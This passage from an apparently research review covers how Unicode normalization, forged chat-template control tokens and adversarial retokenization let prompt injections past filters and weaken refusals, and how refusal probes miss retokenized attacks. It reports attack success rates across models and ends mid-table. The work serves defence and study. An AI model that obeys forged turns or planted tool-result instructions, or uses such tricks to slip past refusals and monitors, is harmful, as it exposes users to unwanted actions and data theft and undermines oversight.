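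Without normalization, a model has to learn from its training data that a styled letter means the same as a plain one. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, alike in design, training data and starting values but with different tokenizers. They tested the models on simple questions in five languages and on altered versions of those questions. Some alterations replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes, and others used styled characters such as circled letters. All fourteen models performed poorly on Unicode formatting. The models are small by current standards, but Altıntaş and colleagues report that the patterns persisted across model sizes.

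### When the filter and the model receive different text

Normalization can create a problem if it happens in only one part of a system. Suppose a filter normalizes its own copy of a message, and the software then sends the original to a model whose tokenizer does not normalize. A purchasing assistant might have a limit of 1,000 items per order. If a user asks for 10⁶ items, the filter's NFKC step turns this into 106 and the order passes, but the model receives the original request for a million. NFKC_Casefold makes the problem worse because it also deletes invisible characters. The filter approves a harmless sentence, and the model receives the same sentence with a hidden instruction written in those characters.

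The reverse happens when the tokenizer normalizes and the filter does not. Suppose a company's block list stores the code name "Café" with é as one code point, and an incoming message contains the name with é as two code points.

1. The filter compares the code points, finds no match and passes the message on.
2. Qwen3's tokenizer applies NFC, which joins the letter and the accent.
3. The model receives exactly the ids that the blocked name would have produced.

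A later search of the stored messages will miss the name for the same reason. With NFC, the mismatch affects only canonically equivalent spellings, but an NFKC tokenizer would extend it to full-width, circled and other styled letters. A guard model with its own tokenizer can produce either mismatch, even if nobody meant to add a normalization step.

A filter can also run its check too early, before a later step changes the result. Unicode has a single character, ㎒, for the abbreviation "MHz". If a filter converts text to lower case and then applies NFKC, the character survives the first step and becomes "MHz" in the second. The new capitals then fail to match "mhz" in a lower-case block list. To compare text without regard to case or compatibility differences, the Unicode Consortium therefore folds case twice:

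NFKD(toCasefold(NFKD(toCasefold(NFD(X)))))

Two strings match if this gives the same result for both. The second round handles any capitals that the first NFKD step produces.

Joining pieces of text causes similar trouble. An "a" and a combining circumflex are each in NFC, but together they should become "â". A program that checks a message piece by piece as it arrives can therefore approve every piece without checking the final text. Zhang and Cao ran into a related problem when they cut long texts for parallel processing. Qwen3's tokenizer normalizes a certain Hindi letter to a base letter and a mark, then groups the mark with a slash that follows it, so cutting the text between the letter and the slash would change the tokens. Without a check for such cases, cuts changed the output for 2.1% of deliberately difficult test strings.

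A system avoids all of these gaps if it makes every change first, including the tokenizer's own normalization, then checks the final string and gives that same string to the model. The drawback is that any damage the changes do to the text also reaches the model.

### Measured benefits

The most detailed measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, which are classifiers much like some guard models. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a detector and tested them on RAID, a benchmark that includes twelve ways of disguising AI-written text. They normalized the training text, the test text, both, or neither. The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each version caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

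| Training text | Text under test | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| raw | normalized | 96.57% |
| normalized | normalized | 94.52% |
| raw | raw | 93.78% |
| normalized | raw | 79.48% |

Nearly all of the difference came from two disguises, homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. A detector trained on normalized text but tested on raw text caught only 11.05% of the texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text instead raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalizing both the training text and the test text raised both rates to 96.98%, the same as for undisguised text.

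Normalizing the training text made the detector worse because it led to the removal of useful examples. RAID contains many copies of the same articles with different disguises, and normalization turned some disguised copies back into the originals. Mady and colleagues' software then deleted the duplicates, which made up 35.4% of the rows in a sample, so the detector was not trained on those disguises. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of normalization and deduplication. The exact percentages are uncertain because three training runs of one version differed by as much as 10.68 points, but that variation is too small to explain the near-total failures on the two disguises.

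The four Unicode normalization forms would not have produced these gains, because they change neither homoglyphs nor zero-width spaces. Mady and colleagues used a much broader procedure that replaced homoglyphs listed in a hand-picked table, simplified punctuation, removed accents, deleted Unicode's format characters and collapsed repeated spaces. It made almost no difference on benchmarks without disguised characters, and it could not undo paraphrasing. All the tests were in English.

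In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) used data from a 2024 competition to identify four kinds of successful attack on models with several layers of defence: using program code, writing characters as ASCII codes, splitting words, and misleading the model through context. Maloyan recommends normalizing input and keeping system instructions separate from other text. Layered defences reduced the attack success rate from 90% to between 15 and 25%, but that drop is the combined effect of all the layers. Unicode normalization probably contributes little against these attacks, because attackers can write all four in plain ASCII, which no Unicode normalization form changes. A normalizer that decoded character codes and rejoined split words could do more, but it would be more likely to misread ordinary messages.

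Normalization has a clearer benefit when it only makes data consistent. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) reports a test of a syntactic parser on a language whose script adds a dot, the *nuqta*, to some letters. Writers had encoded the dotted letters in more than one way. Applying NFKC to both the training and the test data took almost no effort and raised accuracy by 0.29 percentage points, to 87.38%.

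### What normalization can damage

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFKC can change the meaning of mathematical notation. It turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25, and 5¼ into 51⁄4, which looks like fifty-one quarters. Mathematicians also use bold, script and other styles of the same letter for different quantities, and NFKC replaces them all with the plain letter.

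Deleting invisible characters can break emoji, misspell words and change what a word means. The Consortium's example is a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names" without it. Case folding merges some German words, such as *Maße* (dimensions) and *Masse* (mass). Removing accents, as Mady and colleagues' procedure does, would also remove the vowel marks from Arabic. In *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, three words of an Arabic sentence became unknown tokens in mBERT, an older Google model, after the marks were removed.

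Even NFC can remove information needed to debug code. Two file names may look the same but store é differently, so a program may fail because it treats them as different files. If a programmer pastes both names into a chat with a Qwen3 model, the tokenizer makes them identical before the model receives them, so the model can't find the cause of the error from the pasted text.

### Matching the method to the input

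A system can apply the strictest treatment to names that a computer compares, such as user names, web addresses and the names of an agent's tools. It can compare their NFKC_Casefold forms, use skeletons to look for confusable names, and ask for a different name if there is a conflict. The Unicode Consortium's rules for email addresses vary the treatment within one line of text. The part before the @ sign must be in NFKC and must not mix number systems. The display name, which people read, only has to be in NFC and may contain several alphabets and emoji.

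NFC is a sensible default for ordinary prose, and web standards recommend it for all content, but it needs a separate rule for invisible characters. A filter can check both the NFC text and a more heavily normalized copy, and treat a match in either as a reason to act. This avoids the purchasing assistant's problem because the NFC text still contains the 10⁶ that the model will receive. Only the filter should use skeletons, and because they flag so many innocent words, a skeleton match should lead to a closer look before anyone blocks the message.

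Software should leave mathematics, code and files that an agent will edit unchanged, and warn about unusual characters. If the model's tokenizer applies NFC, the software can write out the code points when a difference that NFC removes matters. Developers who train a guard model should keep the disguised examples in the training data and normalize only the messages that the finished model checks.

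## Control tokens and text that imitates them

Stripping and normalization change a message's characters, but a tokenizer can also turn the same characters into different ids. This matters most when the characters spell out a control token.

When anyone can download a model, its control strings (the text forms of the chat template's control tokens) are public. Suppose a web page contains the string that opens a system turn, and an agent's search tool returns that page. The serving software pastes the page into the conversation before tokenization. The tokenizer has no record of which characters came from the template and which from the page, so it converts the string to the same reserved id in either case. The model then receives what looks like a genuine system turn in the middle of a tool result. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the serving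 program vLLM converted six such markers this way, in user messages as well as tool results.

The request, the served text and the audit log show the same characters whichever token ids the model received. Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on an early Qwen model, gives the harmless example of a line of code that prints the name of the end-of-text marker. By default, the tokenizer turns this line into four tokens, one of which is 151643, the reserved id that marks the end of a document. If the tokenizer treats the line as ordinary text, it produces eight tokens, none of them reserved.

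### How the default came about

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of special-token attacks to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, a visitor types database commands into a form and the site's database runs them. Both problems arise when software mixes commands and data in one string.

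Qwen's developers knew of the risk early on. Their first tokenizer treated control strings in a text as ordinary characters "to avoid injection attacks", according to a comment in the code. *refactor tokenization and update readme* records the reversal of this default, with a notice that injection prevention was now off. In their note, Qwen's developers still call the old behaviour correct, but explain that it conflicted with "(albeit unsafe) practice in the community" and gave other developers an extra step. Qwen's own code for building chats kept the protection for message text, so the change mainly exposed developers who assembled prompts themselves.

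Mistral's first tokenizer spelled out the markers around a user's instructions in ordinary tokens, so users could type the markers too. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that later versions use markers that exist only as ids and correspond to no string. This should prevent users from forging markers, but it depends on the software that runs the model. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested Mistral's Ministral-3-8B with its standard tokenizer, which converted typed markers to reserved ids.

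### Measuring what a reserved id adds

Researchers already knew that forged turns work. Zhan and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which wrapping a planted instruction in the model's chat template raised its success rate from about 5% to 32% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. A forged turn both looks like a turn boundary and contains the reserved token ids. When Chang and colleagues wrote the template in look-alike characters, success on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%. This changed the characters and the ids together, so the test couldn't show which mattered.

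Zhan and colleagues kept the bytes fixed and changed only the ids. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the tool that the attacker named. For each case, they encoded the same forged boundary in three ways:

- Reserved: the markers have their reserved ids, as they do by default.
- Split: the markers consist of ordinary tokens.
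- Matched: the markers have their reserved ids, but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are in smaller pieces than usual, so that the total number of tokens is the same as in Split.

The Matched condition is a control for length. Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a different token sequence might change the model's behaviour even if reserved ids had no effect. Zhan and colleagues therefore define the identity gap as

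Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

where ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of cases in which the attack succeeds. Matched and Split have the same bytes and the same number of tokens, so the gap measures what the reserved ids add. For comparison, a Plaintext condition replaces the markers with plain labels such as "System:".

The tests covered 400 cases of direct harm, where the instruction calls for a harmful action, and 400 of data stealing. Because serving software can give slightly different answers from run to run even without random sampling, Zhan and colleagues ran every test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant each time.

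| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
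| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout, so the extra tokens hardly mattered. The reserved ids made a difference of 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. On Llama-3.1, the forged boundary succeeded in 98.2% of direct-harm cases with its reserved ids and in 39.7% without them, and the attacker would have done better with plain labels.

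Qwen3-8B differed from the other models, with a gap of 8 points for direct harm and close to zero for data stealing. Markers in ordinary tokens still worked far better than plain labels, and the model evidently recognises the markers by their spelling. Changing the case of one letter in each marker reduced the attack's success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but by less than 10 on the other models.

Recognising a marker from its spelling seems to take some reasoning. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched this off, the attack's success rate in the Split condition fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Success with reserved ids rose slightly, so the gap between the two widened from 8 points to 50. The share of Split cases in which the model called no tool at all rose from 25% to 64%, so in most of the cases where the attack stopped working, the model didn't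 return to the user's task either. The pattern was weaker in the larger Qwen3-32B, where the gap grew from about 18 points to 35.

These results contradict an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B by Deng and colleagues, in which splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got almost the same result when they measured that probability, but it started above 99% in every case they included, which left little room to show an effect. When they let the model produce a full response, the same kind of splitting lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points. On Llama-3.1, even the probability fell by 40 points.

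The gaps are smaller in longer tasks. On AgentDojo, which counts an attack only if the agent reaches the attacker's goal, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Attacks of every kind succeed less often there, so reserved ids add fewer points. The relative effect can still be large. In the banking tasks, attack success on Llama-3.1 fell from 22.5% with reserved ids to 6.7% without them.

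### One learned vector

Zhan and colleagues tested how much depends on a marker's embedding by keeping the Reserved token sequence and replacing only the vector at each marker. They ran all 510 direct-harm cases in the benchmark.

| Vector at the marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| another control token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| the nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
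| the average of the tokens that spell the marker | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| for comparison, the Split condition | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama-3.1, a single suitable vector was enough to give the planted instruction its full effect. The vector of a control token for built-in tool calls worked nearly as well as that of a turn marker. Averaging the vectors of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker recovered only part of the effect. The Qwen3-8B figures are less informative because the reserved ids added little on that model.

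Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, appears to give the vector this authority. Zhan and colleagues measured how strongly three models favoured the attacker's tool over the user's, before and after this training. Before tuning, reserved markers made no difference to one model and slightly weakened the attack on the other two, but after tuning they strengthened it on all three. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat the markers' vectors as a signal that a new turn with instructions has begun, because the markers appear only at real turn boundaries during tuning. A forged marker has the same vector, so it has the same effect.

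Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens removes that signal, but attackers who adapt to the defence can recover most of their success.

### The usual option and the markers it misses

Hugging Face's tokenizer library has an option, `split_special_tokens`, that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. The library's documentation page, *Tokenizer*, lists it as off by default. Switching it on gives the Split condition, but only for tokens that the model's configuration labels "special". Many configurations don't apply that label to the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. *How to understand the special tokens?*, a forum thread, shows a typical Qwen tokenizer in which the turn markers have the label and the tool and reasoning markers don't, although all of them have reserved ids.

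The label has another purpose, which probably explains the omission. Software that turns a model's output into text can skip special tokens so that users don't see them. This works for turn markers, but the software that runs an agent needs the tool markers to find tool calls in the output. lucianommartins (2026), a vLLM contributor, reports that Google's Gemma 4 labels these markers special, so vLLM removed them from the output by default, which broke the code that extracts tool calls and reasoning. A developer can avoid this by leaving the label off, but then the option no longer covers those markers when they appear in the input. The uncovered markers are especially exposed because an agent reads material from strangers through tool results.

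Yang and colleagues measured how common the problem is among the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, keeping the 256 that had a chat template and control tokens and loaded without running custom code. They put control strings in a user message and checked the resulting ids. All 256 tokenizers produced reserved ids by default, and 56.6% still did with the option on. That share was 85% for Qwen models and 72% for DeepSeek's, but zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

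Zhan and colleagues audited 400 popular chat models and grouped those whose tokenizers behaved identically, which gave 67 configurations. In 33 of them, the option missed at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could forge. These configurations covered 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. The two audits' percentages differ because they selected models and counted markers differently, but both found that the option missed the same kinds of marker. Neither audit shows how many running services are vulnerable, because a service can encode messages separately or refuse any that contain control strings. OpenAI's tiktoken library, for example, can raise an error when it finds one.

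The missed markers help attackers. Zhan and colleagues forged a tool result using only these markers and found identity gaps of 9 to 20 points on the four models they tested. The attack was weaker than a forged system turn on every model.

### Encoding the template and the messages separately

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, nameless tokenization, lets the template produce control tokens and prevents messages from doing so. It works in three steps:

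1. The software copies the tokenizer and empties the copy's table of control strings. The copy still encodes ordinary text as before.
2. It fills in the chat template with a placeholder for each message. Any control string in the result must have come from the template, so the software writes its id directly.
3. It puts the messages back and uses the copy to encode everything that isn't a control string from the template.

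The copy of the tokenizer used in nameless tokenization can't produce a control id from any text, so the software doesn't need a list of forbidden strings. Of the 16,415 altered control strings that Yang and colleagues tested, 27.3% produced a reserved id by default, 5.1% did with the usual option, and none did with nameless tokenization.

The guarantee holds only if the emptied table was the only possible source of the control ids. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found that the Kimi-K2 model keeps five tool markers in its ordinary vocabulary, where the merge rules might still produce them. They had to add a step that finds a tokenization without those five tokens. They also warn against skipping normalization and pre-tokenization by sending text straight to the byte-pair encoder. This shortcut lost leading spaces, some accents and every emoji, but it worked on plain control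 strings, so a quick test would have missed the fault.

Separate encoding has almost no effect on ordinary text. Nameless tokenization produced the same ids as standard tokenization on all of Yang and colleagues' attack-free prompts, and Zhan and colleagues' encoder changed no token in 545 ordinary tool outputs. Separate encoding also helps with text that legitimately contains control strings, such as a log of a chatbot's prompts. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 tasks that required models to copy, inspect or edit such text. Models got 8.5% right with standard tokenization, partly because a model that copies a marker can emit the id that ends its turn. Nameless tokenization raised accuracy to 59.9%. Deleting the control strings instead lowered it to 2.2%, and replacing them with placeholders or look-alike characters gave 23 to 24%.

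The effect on attacks was mixed. Yang and colleagues gave five models 296 short texts to classify or answer questions about, each with an added instruction to output a certain string instead. They varied only the markers before the instruction.

| Markers before the instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| misspelled turn markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
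| forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

The forged tool result shows the largest improvement, though only two of the models had a tool role to forge, and nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3.8-27B.

Nameless tokenization raised the average success rate of forged system turns. It keeps the forged instruction inside the user's message, next to text that looks like a boundary, instead of in a separate system turn, and on average the models followed it more often there. Success rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. Deleting or replacing the control strings also raised the average, to between 60 and 65%. Nameless tokenization can also interfere with other defences. On a model trained to keep instructions and data separate, it raised the success rate of forged system turns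 from 20.6% to 63.2%.

### When the look of a boundary is enough

On Llama-3.1-8B, reserved ids raised the attack success rate by 58 points in Zhan and colleagues' direct-harm test, but by only 0.3 points in Yang and colleagues' test of a forged user turn. The second increase was small because the attack already succeeded 99.7% of the time when the same markers were written in ordinary tokens.

The tests differ in how readily the model follows the inserted instruction. Yang and colleagues put a harmless request in the user's message, where instructions normally appear, and Llama followed it 63% of the time with no markers at all. Anything that looked like a new turn raised that rate to almost 100%, so real control-token ids could raise it only slightly further. Zhan and colleagues instead put the instruction in a tool result and asked for a harmful action or private data.

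A further test by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They added one sentence to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | No markers | Forged user turn, ordinary tokens | Forged user turn, reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
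| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

With the warning in place, reserved ids raised the attack success rate by 48 points on Llama, close to what Zhan and colleagues found, and by 76 points on Ministral. Both models followed the warning when the instruction came as plain text, but not when a reserved marker seemed to end the user's message. The ids made little difference on Gemma, where nearly all attacks failed, or on gpt-oss-20b, where nearly all succeeded. On Qwen3.8-27B, they mattered more in the tool channel, where the success rate was 53.4% with them and 0.7% without.

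The reserved id therefore matters most when a model would otherwise be unlikely to follow the text. Text that looks like a boundary marker is enough when the model is already likely to comply or when, like Qwen3-8B, it can infer a new turn from the marker's spelling. Deleting the markers sometimes blocks more attacks than nameless tokenization because it removes the spelling as well as the ids. With the warning in place, the forged turn succeeded on Ministral 0.7% of the time with deletion, compared with 23.3% with nameless tokenization. However, deletion damages any text that needs the markers.

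Text can also imitate a role without any markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to measure which role a model assigns to each token. The training texts were identical except for the role markers around them, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers assigned the whole conversation to the user. Writing style affected the role the model assigned more than the real markers did. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

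Ye and colleagues conclude that role boundaries do not survive in a model's internal representations. That fits the behaviour of gpt-oss-20b, which followed the planted instruction in Yang and colleagues' tests regardless of the markers. The conclusion is too strong for Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5, whose behaviour changed greatly when only the token ids changed. A developer can measure how much a model depends on reserved ids by running the same injections under both encodings, as Zhan and colleagues did. The test has to record the token ids because the text is the same in both.

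## How splitting the same text differently changes refusals

Splitting a request into unusual tokens can weaken a model's refusals, even when the text itself is unchanged. Models understand text split this way surprisingly well, but their safety training does not always carry over to it.

### How well models understand split text

*Broken Tokens?* tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, changing how the prompts were split into tokens but not their text. One version of each prompt used randomly chosen smaller tokens, and another used single characters. The table shows what share of its usual performance each model kept.

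| Model | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did best on prompts with canonical tokenization also kept the most of their performance when the text was split differently, and finer splits generally lowered performance more. Some losses were large and don't show in the averages. On a set of easy science questions, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 48.4% when the text was split into tokens at random.

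Some unusual splits improve a model's performance. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping the digits from the right instead, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Models learn to answer prompts split into single characters fluently during instruction tuning. Before tuning, they responded with garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear", although they had evidently understood something. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B repeated split words correctly 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the tuned version. But neither version could reliably tell a split word from a misspelled one. When asked which of two words contained a mistake, the untuned version was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. *Broken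 Tokens?* concludes that models take split words for misspellings. An untuned model continues in the same style, while a tuned model has learned to reply in good English however badly the user spells.

### How a model reassembles words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model internally recovers a word that has been split into pieces. They split words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", then compared the model's activations at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary. For 93.2% of the split words, the closest embedding in at least one layer of Llama-2-7B was that of the original word. These matches were most frequent around the middle of the network. When typing errors caused the split, the model recovered the intended word only about 40% of the time.

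In each layer of these models, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Busigin and Pinter (2026) found in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that Llama-2-7B starts to reassemble words in its second layer. Attention carries information about a word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece's own vector.

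Busigin and Pinter tested this by copying attention outputs between words that end in the same piece. Llama-2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". When the model processed "err" and "or", they replaced the second layer's attention output at "or" with the one from "poor". The model's later activations then resembled those for "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between the two words. The same two stages appeared in twelve models, within the first 6 to 30% of their layers.

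The model may misread a word even when the split makes sense to a person. It processes "ad" and "vanced" almost exactly as it does "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that models given text split into single characters depend on the words they reassemble from it. Removing those words from the activations in early layers sharply reduced accuracy. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in those layers reduced both word recovery and accuracy. The models therefore don't seem to reason over the letters directly.

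The number of recovered words does not explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 53.8% of the words in any layer and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Llama recovered most of its words in later layers, and removing those words had little effect on its answers, so they may have been recovered too late to be useful.

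Reassembly also leaves traces of the original split. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2-7B differently split copies of the same programming prompts at many points during its pretraining and measured how far each split moved the activations at the end of the prompt. As training went on, the movement shrank in the early and middle layers but never disappeared, and it grew at the last layer. Typing errors produced the same pattern. The last layer in their measurements differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so the growth there may have little to do with meaning. The remaining differences do affect answers. The model solved some programming problems with a different split that it had failed with the canonical one, even over repeated attempts.

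### Differences between languages

Random retokenization generally does less harm in English than in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* tested 27 languages on six tasks. On average, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its performance when the text was retokenized, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7%. The losses were generally larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

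Alternative tokenizations also make a prompt longer, which could itself cause the losses, so a further test used only those with at most 5% more tokens than the canonical one. On a set of science questions, accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and rose slightly in French, but it fell from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. Moving the token boundaries evidently reduces accuracy in some languages even when the length hardly changes.

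In some languages, the tokenizer already cuts text so finely that few other splits are possible. Qwen3's tokenizer cuts Kannada, a language of southern India, nearly into single characters, and random retokenization lowered the model's accuracy only from 47.4% to 44.1%. Gemma's tokenizer uses longer pieces for Kannada, which allows far more alternative splits, and Gemma's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 44.6%.

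These tests measured accuracy, not refusals. The evidence on refusals comes from English requests, so it is unknown whether refusals weaken further in languages such as Hungarian, where retokenization harms understanding more.

### The effect on refusals

A 2025 study by Geh and colleagues showed that retokenizing a harmful request can make a safety-trained model less likely to refuse it. To find out why, Wolf and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B, using harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark.

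| Tokenization of the request | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| canonical | 0.0% |
| random, with 21 to 40 extra tokens | 22.8% |
| adversarial | 40.0% |

The adversarial tokenizations came from an automated search for ones that weaken refusals. The random tokenizations involved no search, yet more than a fifth of the attempts using them produced an unsafe response.

Wolf and colleagues treat this as mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining data contains word fragments in many different contexts, which probably teaches the model to assemble words from pieces. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse requests only in their canonical tokenization. The model can therefore understand a retokenized request well enough to answer it, but fail to refuse because the tokenization is unfamiliar.

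The effect of a split is hard to predict. In a separate test on harmless sentences, Wolf and colleagues tried 526 single splits and measured how each changed the probability that the untuned OLMo-2-7B gave to a fixed continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about 10%, and 39% of the splits raised it. But in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" made the continuation about 56 times less probable. When they applied many splits at once, the probability fell for every sentence, and how fast it fell depended more on the sentence than on how the sentence was split.

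The 40% figure is probably too high. A guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified the responses as safe or unsafe. When a person checked 56 responses it had flagged in an earlier round of testing, 39 were harmful answers, and most of the others were refusals or unrelated to the request. The error rate may have changed since then. A second automated judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave lower rates than Llama-Guard in every comparison. Since most of the flagged responses in the sample were harmful, Llama-Guard's errors are unlikely to account for the whole effect.

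Adversarial retokenization also worked on two other small models, raising unsafe responses from 1.0% to 32.0% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.0% to 38.5% on Gemma-3-4B. It also strengthened jailbreak wrappers, which surround a request with text meant to prevent a refusal. On OLMo-2-7B, the wrappers succeeded 12.0% of the time by themselves and 68.0% when the search also chose the tokenization.

None of these models has more than about 7 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-7B performed worst on split text in *Broken Tokens?*. Larger models may do better. In the multilingual study, Qwen3-14B lost less accuracy than Qwen3-8B on all four tasks compared. But better accuracy does not guarantee more reliable refusals, because a model that understands split text better can also better answer a harmful request written in it.

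### What the probes found

Wolf and colleagues used two probes to find out what OLMo-2-7B loses when it stops refusing. The refusal probe learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the topic probe learned to sort harmful requests into six subjects, such as malware or fraud. They trained both on the model's activations at the last token before its reply, using only canonical prompts, and then applied them without further training to 63 new harmful requests.

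| Tokenization of the request | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| random, with as many extra tokens as the adversarial one | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| adversarial | 0.317 | 0.587 |

1. With canonical tokens, the refusal probe classified all 63 requests as harmful. The topic probe identified the subject of 48. Always guessing the most common subject would have been right about 35% of the time.
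2. Random retokenization made both probes worse. The refusal probe now recognised 38 requests as harmful, and the topic probe got 36 subjects right.
3. Adversarial retokenization reduced the refusal probe's count to 20, but the topic probe still got 37 right, one more than with random splits.

Random and adversarial tokenizations both have many extra tokens, so comparing them separates the effect of the amount of splitting from the effect of where the splits fall. The amount of splitting accounts for part of the refusal probe's decline, and the choice of splits accounts for the rest. The topic probe's decline comes from the amount of splitting alone.

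The adversarial search therefore weakened the signal associated with refusal without further obscuring what the request was about. A successful attack needs both, because a model can't usefully answer a request if it can't identify the topic. A monitor relying on this refusal probe would have missed 43 of the 63 attacked requests.

Changing the tokenization can disrupt more than refusal, however. When Wolf and colleagues searched for tokenizations that would fool the topic probe, that probe failed on 36 of the 49 requests it had classified correctly, while the refusal probe still recognised about 90% of all the requests as harmful. Each search mainly damaged its own target. This comparison used tokenizations from before Wolf and colleagues corrected an error in their evaluation, so the exact numbers may have changed.

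A low probe score could mean that the signal is gone, or that it has moved to a direction in the activations that the probe does not use. Wolf and colleagues argue that it is gone, because a newly fitted probe did no better on the original model. But they fitted the new probe to the same model's canonical activations, so it could not have learned a new direction. A probe trained on retokenized requests would be a better test.

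Wolf and colleagues tried to predict the attack's success from the canonical prompt, using either how strongly the model leaned towards refusing or the refusal probe's confidence. Neither measure was usefully better than chance. A firm refusal in normal tests can still fail when the request's tokens change. These predictions also used the earlier tokenizations.

### Restoring refusals by steering

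Probes show only that the refusal signal and the refusals weaken together. To test whether the missing signal causes the failures, Wolf and colleagues restored it. They defined a "refusal direction" as the difference between the model's average layer 16 activations on harmful and harmless canonical requests. They then added this direction to the activations while the model answered the 80 attacked requests that had produced unsafe responses.

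| Added to the activations | Refusals | Unsafe responses |
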